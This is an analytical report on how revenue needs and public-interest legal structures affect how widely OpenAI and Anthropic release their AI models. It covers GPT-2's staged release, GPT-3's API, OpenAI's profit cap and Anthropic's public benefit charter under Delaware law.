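# How revenue needs and public-interest mandates shape how widely AI developers release their models

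## What a developer decides when it releases a model

A company that trains an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. A formal commitment to the public and a need for very large revenues complicate this decision for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later capped what its investors could earn. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Both companies need the revenue because training and running models takes enormous amounts of computing, which they contract for years ahead.

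A developer's public-interest commitments could favour a narrow release if the model is dangerous, or a wide one if it is useful. The need for revenue mostly favours a wide release, but some users cost more to serve than they pay, and a company short of computing power may not want them. Working out which pressure decided a given release requires some calculation and some knowledge of company law.

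### From internal use to open weights

People speak of a model as released or unreleased, but there are many positions in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the models of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. At one end is the fully closed model. Next comes staged release, in which the developer makes a model available in steps and looks for harm in the intervals, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Then come hosted access through a simple web page, access through an API (an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud partner's computers), downloadable models, and fully open ones with their training data and code. For a company that sells its models, the range looks roughly like this:

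| Choice | Who can use the model | Money | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Computing cost and no sales, though the model may speed up research | All of it |
| Vetted customers | Organisations it has picked | Few buyers, so little revenue unless the price is high; vetting takes staff time | Can monitor each customer and cut it off |
| Paid API | Any customer it accepts | A charge for each unit of use | Can monitor, filter, slow down or close accounts |
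| Subscription | Anyone who pays | A fixed fee, against a cost that rises with use | The same, plus usage limits |
| Free public service | Anyone in the countries it serves | A cost, with no fee to cover it | The same |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No fee per request and no serving cost | Almost none |

Anthropic charges many customers by the token, a small unit of text, code or image, and sells individuals monthly subscriptions at a fixed price (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

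Open weights are the only option in the table that the developer cannot reverse. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people who hold the weights can disable safeguards, retrain the model for harmful purposes and ignore any later fix. With an API, the developer can see how people use the model and stop them by closing their accounts, though this control is imperfect because, as Solaiman noted, customers share passwords and screens.

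Giving weights only to approved people has worked badly. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Meta approved academics and others case by case to receive the weights of its language model LLaMA, but according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), the weights were on a file-sharing network a week later. A developer that is serious about restricting a model therefore keeps the weights private and controls access through a hosted service.

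One company can occupy several rows at once. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), while it continued to sell its strongest models as a service. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, as Fortune's *anthropic releases its first mythos model to the public* (2026) reported. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. A useful answer to whether Anthropic "released" that model therefore has to specify who got access and which safeguards were on.

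### What breadth consists of

Breadth of deployment means how many people and organisations may use a model, which of its functions they may use, at what price and under what conditions. A developer can expand access in one of these respects while restricting it in another.

A developer decides who can use a model and which functions each user gets. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sketches a scheme for models that are good at hacking. The makers of major operating systems and security products would get the full model with minimal safeguards, because attackers could do the most damage through these companies and the companies are secure enough to protect their credentials. Smaller but trusted organisations would get a version with reduced safeguards. Everyone else would get the ordinary version, with safeguards against cyber functions that attackers could also use. Under this scheme, a model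 could have hundreds of millions of users while only a few dozen firms had access to the dangerous function, so the number of users alone would be a very misleading measure of how widely the model had been released.

The price of using a model can exclude people as effectively as restricting it to approved users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can actually use. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model was more accessible to a student or a small charity because anyone with an account could use it for $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received.

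Developers also release models in some countries and not others, but they do not always choose who gets access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

Permitted uses are the least visible condition of a release. A developer writes them into its terms and can enforce them only while the model runs where the developer can monitor it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* makes this point about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, arguing that a government that holds the weights itself has no need to debate the supplier's usage policy.

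None of these measures shows how much good a release does. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and some could use it to find new poisons. Researchers could run it under tight control and the resulting medicines could still reach anyone who needed them. But wide use has its own public value, partly because it improves safety. Developers learn from a large and varied public about faults and misuses they would never have thought to test for. A company with a duty to the public can cite that duty to justify either tight control or wide release.

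### What it costs to serve a user

Each request to an AI model costs the developer money for computing, whether or not the user pays, while an extra copy of an ordinary computer program costs its maker almost nothing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A year earlier it spent $1.02 billion on serving customers and took in $1.16 billion, so revenue barely covered the cost of running the model, before any spending on research. Wider distribution also costs money. In the 2026 period, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, but 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the fees of the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude.

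API charges rise with use, but subscription fees don't, so a heavy subscriber can cost a developer more than the fee. This is why developers set usage limits. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before Anthropic's accounts were public, described AI use as still partly subsidised. That seems inconsistent with the figures above for Anthropic's customers as a whole, but it may still be true of the heaviest subscribers, since the company can lose money on them even if the average is good.

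Serving free users is purely a cost to the developer unless they generate advertising revenue, subscribe later, or provide data and feedback that improve the product. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the half-year.

When computing is scarce, the accounting cost of serving free users understates the real cost. Anthropic described its computing in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and said that demand had consistently exceeded supply. Chip time that goes to free users is then unavailable to paying customers, researchers and safety testers, so the real cost is the value of the best of those other uses. A company in this position can buy more computing at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

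Safeguards use computing too, for instance when a second model checks every request and answer for signs of weapons work. An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose a developer has one million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and it spends $12 a month on computing to serve each of them. Suppose also that safeguards raise the serving cost by either 1% or 25%.

| Invented example, per month | No safeguards | Safeguards add 1% | Safeguards add 25% |
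|---|---|---|---|
| Serving cost per subscriber | $12.00 | $12.12 | $15.00 |
| Margin per subscriber | $8.00 | $7.88 | $5.00 |
| Margin on one million subscribers | $8.00 million | $7.88 million | $5.00 million |
| Margin as a share of revenue | 40% | 39.4% | 25% |
| Subscribers that the original computing can serve | 1,000,000 | about 990,000 | 800,000 |
| Total margin if the developer cannot get more computing | $8.00 million | about $7.80 million | $4.00 million |

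At 1%, the safeguards cost $120,000 a month, which is very unlikely to change any developer's release decision. At 25%, they reduce the margin by three-eighths, or by half if the developer cannot get more computing and must turn away 200,000 subscribers.

The margin has to pay for training the next model, salaries and computing contracts before any of it is profit. If those bills come to $6 million a month, the developer can cover them only with the cheap safeguards. To make up the shortfall with the expensive ones, it could raise the price to $23 and lose some subscribers, run the full checks only on requests in dangerous fields, offer the risky functions only to customers who pay more, or weaken the safeguards.

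The cost of safeguards would probably affect free users first. Suppose each free user costs $2 a month to serve without safeguards, so the $8 margin from one subscriber covers four of them. If safeguards raise serving costs by 25%, each free user costs $2.50 and the subscriber's margin falls to $5, which covers only two. A company that takes more care over safety may therefore have a stronger financial reason to serve fewer people, even if nobody there thinks the model is too dangerous for the public.

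### What the legal form lets directors do

If a release would be profitable but risky, the directors' options depend partly on the kind of organisation they run.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors answer to its stated purpose. They can refuse to release a model, and no investor has a claim to the lost profit. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to pay for computing. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the organization created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it "scale".

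A capped-profit company limits each investor's total return to a set multiple of the investment and gives the excess to a nonprofit. The cap limits the reward for a risky release but does not by itself give directors the authority to refuse one. At OpenAI, that authority came from the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary. Investors below the cap still gained from additional profit, as they would in any other company.

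Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may refuse a profitable release for the public's sake or approve it, depending on how they weigh these interests.

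Directors of an ordinary company must act in the interests of the company and its stockholders, but courts give them a lot of freedom in deciding how. They can refuse to release a model because they fear lawsuits, regulators or a ruined reputation. Their legal position is weak if they say openly that they are permanently giving up stockholders' money purely to protect the public.

On paper, an ordinary board can often refuse to release a model, and a PBC board can often approve the release. The two forms differ only where holding back would cost stockholders money even in the long run, and such cases are hard to identify from outside because almost any restriction can be defended as prudent business. Much also depends on who picks the directors, since a duty to balance interests probably has more effect when directors do not owe their seats to investors. A trust whose members have no financial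 stake in Anthropic generally has the power to elect a majority of the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's for-profit company (a PBC since October 2025), appoints all of that company's directors.

### Why a narrow release is hard to explain

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms, but not to the public, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Observers gave several explanations for the limited release.

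Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos out of caution, and some outsiders were convinced. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary and repeated Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Test evidence supports this worry. Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

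Other developers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power and presenting a business constraint as a safety decision. *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* reports this view but offers little evidence for it. The constraint could be that the model costs too much per request to sell widely, or that Anthropic has too few chips to serve everyone at any price customers would accept. Anthropic later admitted that it was always short of computing power, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

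A third suspicion was that the limited release was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch with that of GPT-2, which OpenAI promoted as highly capable while withholding it as dangerous, though the article allowed that Anthropic's caution might be justified. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) adds another possible motive, protection against copying, since rivals can learn a good deal from a model's answers if they can ask it enough questions.

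Regulation explains some release decisions, though not the April one. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he did not object to extensive testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulators run the access tiers. When a government influences a release decision, the outcome is poor evidence of what the company would have done by itself.

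These causes should leave different evidence. A company that was only short of computing power would ration access by price, queue or usage limit, and would have little reason to ask about a customer's line of work. A company facing high costs would charge a high price. A cautious company would probably limit the dangerous functions in particular, and relax those limits once it has better safeguards or the people at risk have had time to prepare. A government restriction would follow a dated order. Marketing is the hardest motive to detect, because a sincerely cautious company gets the same publicity. The choice of partners for Mythos Preview fits caution better than shortage, but a company that was also short of computing power would have given up little by choosing them.

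Wide releases also have competing explanations. Anthropic may have put Fable 5 on general sale in June because it was satisfied with its new safeguards, but Fortune noted that the company had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier.

Even clear proof that a developer acted cautiously would not show that a mandate was the reason. On 30 September 2026 Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary company, announced its Gemini 4 Argon model and at first limited it to selected cybersecurity workers. Fear of liability or regulators could explain both that decision and Anthropic's in April. Showing that a profit cap or public-benefit duty made the difference would require a case in which OpenAI or Anthropic turned down revenue that an ordinary company in the same position would have taken.

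## 2015–2020: OpenAI's staged release, profit cap and paid interface

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Amazon's cloud business and other donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

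The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". "Safely" was the only limit they put on distribution, but it meant they never promised to release everything. The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word, but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text with it on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later.

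OpenAI's plan to live on donations did not last. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023). In 2017 it was already spending $7.9 million on cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its expenses, according to AI Business (2019).

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, shortly before Clark (2018), who worked there, attached it to his testimony to Congress that April. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must act above all in humanity's interest. But OpenAI no longer claimed to be free of financial pressure. It now expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest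 that could compromise broad benefit.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. It committed to using its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter has no rule for weighing these commitments against each other, so OpenAI's directors could have cited it to justify either a wide or a narrow release.

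OpenAI's mission statement changed more slowly than its finances. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording in OpenAI's tax filings from year to year. In 2018, OpenAI dropped a pledge to share its plans openly, but it still described itself as unconstrained by financial return after taking on investors in 2019.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 was the first model OpenAI held back. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full version's weights, the dataset and the training code.

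OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing, and called its decision to withhold the model an experiment that might not be right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. Three people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to help start Anthropic.

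In May OpenAI turned this into a programme of staged release:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | None announced for the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners in AI and security could use the 774 million and 1.5 billion versions |
| August | 774 million | Four research institutions were studying the full model |
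| November | 1.5 billion | Nothing left to withhold: code and full weights public |

OpenAI at first labelled the two smallest versions of GPT-2 as having 117 million and 345 million parameters. Synced (2019) dates the last step of the staged release to 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work misuse would still require, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also looked for evidence of real-world use and tried to infer uses it could not observe. Among its partners, Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined potential misuse by extremists,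 and the University of Oregon examined bias in the model.

Some of the results were worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cites a Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the model's articles, as a propagandist would. Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and it generated propaganda for each.

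Detection was also too weak to rely on. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. On a social network, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 per million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It also cited a Cornell survey in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. That comparison is fair, but comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a larger total change. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so most of the increase came with the August release.

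The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the staged release worked. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it could not see what people did with the model's weights on their own computers.

Critics had attacked the decision from the start. Some researchers called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, mainly because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but took no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong. Supporters of release also compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had let people fake images for years.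 The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media.

The critics' best argument was probably that withholding a model also keeps it from the people who would build defences. OpenAI partly conceded this in November, when it said it was publishing GPT-2's weights in part to make the model's output easier to detect. Until then, its answer had been to share the model with partners it chose itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral body choose who gets early access, since auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

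OpenAI had no product in 2019 and lost no sales by waiting, so its staged release of GPT-2 provides little evidence of how it would trade safety against revenue. Companies without a duty to humanity were also cautious. Hugging Face, which develops language software, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Both were reacting to OpenAI's example, so OpenAI's sense of its mission may have mattered indirectly. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and for most of the year none of them published the full-size model.

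### A company with a ceiling on returns

On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited both fundraising and its mission.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a legal form in which a general partner runs the business, while limited partners supply money or work and share in the profits. The original nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Each limited partner signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this meant losing some or all of their stake.

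The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it at any time, and those members could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019, three of the eight directors were employees: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Money moved through the structure in this order:

1. The company paid its costs. It could also reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI, according to The Economist, so investors had no date on which they could demand a payout.
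2. If the company did have money to distribute, the directors without a stake decided whether to pay investors and employees.
3. Each investor or employee could receive money up to an individually negotiated cap. For investors in the first round, the cap was 100 times their investment.
4. Anything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's announcement does not specify which investors would have been paid first if there had been too little money to pay them all.

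In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that money had returned $1 billion. More generally, an investor who puts in *I* under a cap of *m* times, and would have received *R* in an ordinary company, gets the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*. The nonprofit gets the rest.

| Return on $10 million without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Investor's share of the next dollar |
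|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | All of it |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | All of it |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | None |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | None |

Suppose OpenAI must choose between a cautious release, which would certainly bring this investor $60 million, and a hasty one with an equal chance of bringing $140 million or nothing. The hasty release brings $70 million on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. The cap doesn't affect this choice because every possible return is far below it.

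If all those sums were ten times larger, the cap would matter. The cautious release would bring $600 million. The hasty one would have an equal chance of bringing $1.4 billion or nothing, but the investor could keep only $1 billion of the $1.4 billion. The cap would therefore lower the hasty release's average return to the investor from $700 million to $500 million, and the investor would prefer the cautious one. Once an investor has earned the full $1 billion but not yet received it, further growth brings the investor no benefit, while a disaster could still cost a great deal.

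Once an investor reached the profit cap, the nonprofit would get that investor's share of each extra dollar, giving it a new financial interest in growth. Its directors, who controlled the releases, owed their duty to humanity and could decline the money. But they could also reason that more revenue would pay for more good works.

The dispute was therefore mainly over the height of the cap. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have worked as well. At 10 times, the $10 million investor could keep no more than $100 million, and would already prefer the cautious release in the smaller example above. OpenAI replied that 100 times was in proportion to the risk, and that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors. TheZvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes Brockman as saying that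 in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Musk, who later sued OpenAI over its change of form, took a similar view of the cap to TechCrunch's. Asked in court whether capped profits were compatible with a nonprofit, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but in 2019 and 2020 it was far from returning that much. The cap is therefore unlikely to have made those investors more cautious about GPT-2 or GPT-3. Any restraint the structure provided came from the board's control.

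Later investors got lower caps, as OpenAI had said it expected. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from court disclosures that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contained a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times, which is consistent with Altman's statement.

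The caps may also have been due to rise. The Economist reported in 2023 that, after a rule change, the 100-times cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the first-round investor's $1 billion cap would more than double after four increases, to about $2.07 billion. If the investor's returns grew by less than 20% a year, they would fall further below the cap.

That report is a single sentence in a news article, with no supporting document that a reader could check. The evidence for a 20% rise is much better for Microsoft's stake than for the first-round cap, and it emerged in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 Microsoft board memo under which the $92 billion target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Any such increase had little time to take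 effect, because OpenAI abandoned capped returns when it restructured in 2025.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a related idea in *The Windfall Clause*. AI firms would commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A firm would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's output, then 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% beyond that. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 in a world economy of $268 trillion and owes about $488 billion. OpenAI's cap depended instead on how much each investor had put in, so it could take effect at far lower profits. TheZvi cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that all the caps together came to about $272 billion over the company's life, while a firm in the 2060 example could earn $268 billion every year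 and owe nothing. The Clause also leaves the firm at least half of each extra dollar, because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more, which an investor who had reached OpenAI's cap did not have. Seger and colleagues classify the Clause as a way to share AI's profits, and the cap fits that description too.

### Microsoft's first billion

On 22 July 2019, four months after OpenAI created OpenAI LP, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two companies would build supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investment was more than 120 times what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017.

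OpenAI still did not want to sell products. In its announcement, it acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing, but said "that would mean changing our focus". It intended instead to license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market.

Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would not license anything if doing so was contrary to the mission. If the contract matched this description, OpenAI kept control over release decisions that a developer obliged to hand over every model would lose. But if it refused to license a model, it would still have to find the money for its next one elsewhere, so the freedom to refuse was most useful while OpenAI had plenty of cash and became less useful as its computing bills grew.

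Microsoft could also earn money that a cap on investment returns would not limit. Fortune noted that some of its $1 billion might come back as payments for cloud services. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described three sources of income from the partnership as it later developed: payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on the investment (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). OpenAI had to buy more computing as more people used its models, so Microsoft, as a supplier, had an interest in wide deployment regardless of any cap on its investment returns.

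### GPT-3 behind an API

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June it announced a commercial API for selected customers, but it did not publish GPT-3's weights.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use an API. With an API, OpenAI could also still respond to misuse.

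The arithmetic supports the second reason. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. The data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced that spring had 40 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of GPT-3 needed at least nine of them. GPT-2's weights take up 3 gigabytes at the same precision and fit on an ordinary gaming card. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, a small company would have had the right to run the model but not the hardware to do so.

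OpenAI first offered the API as a private test with a waiting list, and began charging in October 2020. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalisation, and it reviewed customers' applications before allowing their public release. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, about 17 months after the test began, and said progress on safeguards had made this possible. These safeguards included a content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately, though OpenAI still prohibited some uses.

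OpenAI's main decision, to offer GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights, served both safety and revenue. Published weights would have let a competitor with enough hardware sell the model without paying OpenAI, and a spammer use it without OpenAI's knowledge. A company that cared only about profit or only about preventing misuse would have chosen the API, so the decision is not evidence that OpenAI was restrained by its Charter or that investors had overridden it.

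OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, the smallest with about 125 million parameters, and published the weights of none of them. Fear of misuse does not explain well why it withheld the smallest, since anyone could already download the full version of GPT-2, which was much larger. OpenAI may have thought the small models were not worth the trouble of publishing. But in 2019 it had published small versions of GPT-2 first and larger ones as evidence came in, and it dropped that practice with GPT-3, the first model it sold.

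The waiting list is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI kept willing customers out for more than a year, and it cited safeguards when it let them in. A cautious company would do this, but so might a small research laboratory with its first product and a limited supply of chips. OpenAI never published how much revenue it lost because of the list.

Safety and revenue were less closely aligned in September 2020, when Microsoft announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3. Other customers could still use OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft would get the underlying model to build into its own products. Licensing the model to only one company reduced the risk of a leak. It also gave one of the world's largest companies an advantage that no rival could buy, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's language about concentrating power. OpenAI had claimed the right to refuse such a licence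 if it conflicted with the mission, but it granted this one, which was the first prominent case.

Microsoft, which had no charter of this kind and no cap on its investors' returns, also kept its largest language model from the public. In February 2020 it announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, and gave access only to a small group of academics through a private demonstration.

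## 2021–2023: Anthropic's charter and trust, and a chatbot held back

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's GPT-3 project. According to The Decoder, he complained that the company's top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release strategy. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues in December 2020, three months after Microsoft licensed GPT-3. They launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

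Amodei mostly attributes the departure to trust. "It all comes down to trust, and having the same values", he said of his co-founders in a 2024 interview with Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*. He declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI, but a person who spoke with him in 2020 told Perrigo that he distrusted Altman and Brockman. The Decoder reports that he left because he no longer believed the leadership was sincere, not because of technical disagreements. The founders told Vox, in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox, so this is one side's story, told after the two companies had become rivals. Release strategy was evidently part of the quarrel, but it is unclear whether any particular release caused the break.

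The new company had no real business plan. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money, or when", Amodei later told Fortune. At first, it could afford to operate without one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about catastrophic risks from AI, led a $124 million funding round in May 2021, and a $580 million round followed in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million and received non-voting shares. These investors were probably less impatient for sales than most.

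### A public benefit in the charter

OpenAI had to fit its for-profit company around an existing nonprofit. Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted", the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), and they chose a Delaware public benefit corporation. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders wanted to commit the company to safety while letting investors profit. All three were Anthropic's outside counsel, so they knew the founders' intentions but had reason to present the result favourably.

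Anthropic has given an economic argument for being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expected AI to bring the public unusually large harms and benefits. PBC status lets directors weigh those effects against stockholders' financial interests when they decide, for example, "whether to deploy a particular AI system".

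Anthropic has changed the public benefit wording in its charter once. In 2021 the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) read copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and found that every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

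The newer phrase gives a director slightly better grounds for giving up a benefit now to avoid a disaster later, though the older phrase would hardly have prevented a director from doing so. Neither version mentions distribution, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be spread as broadly and evenly as was safely possible. An Anthropic director who wants a narrow release therefore doesn't have to reconcile it with a promise of wide access. The charter also doesn't cap investors' returns, so they gain from every additional dollar of profit.

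### Why Delaware law permits caution without requiring it

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets the rules for such companies. It requires directors to balance three interests but does not rank or weight them.

It also gives directors broad protection. A court will treat a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board believes that a new model would earn $200 million in its first six months but might help a few criminals. If the directors study the evidence, the law protects them equally whether they release the model or wait six months. A stockholder who objected to either decision would have to show that the directors were ill-informed, had a conflict of interest or acted irrationally.

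Owning shares is not by itself a conflict of interest here, unless it would also be one in an ordinary company, so a founder with a very large stake can normally vote on whether to release a profitable model.

Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which would make 2% worth about $19.3 billion. Listing the company would lower the threshold to $2 million, but most shareholders who sued would presumably do so because they had lost money.

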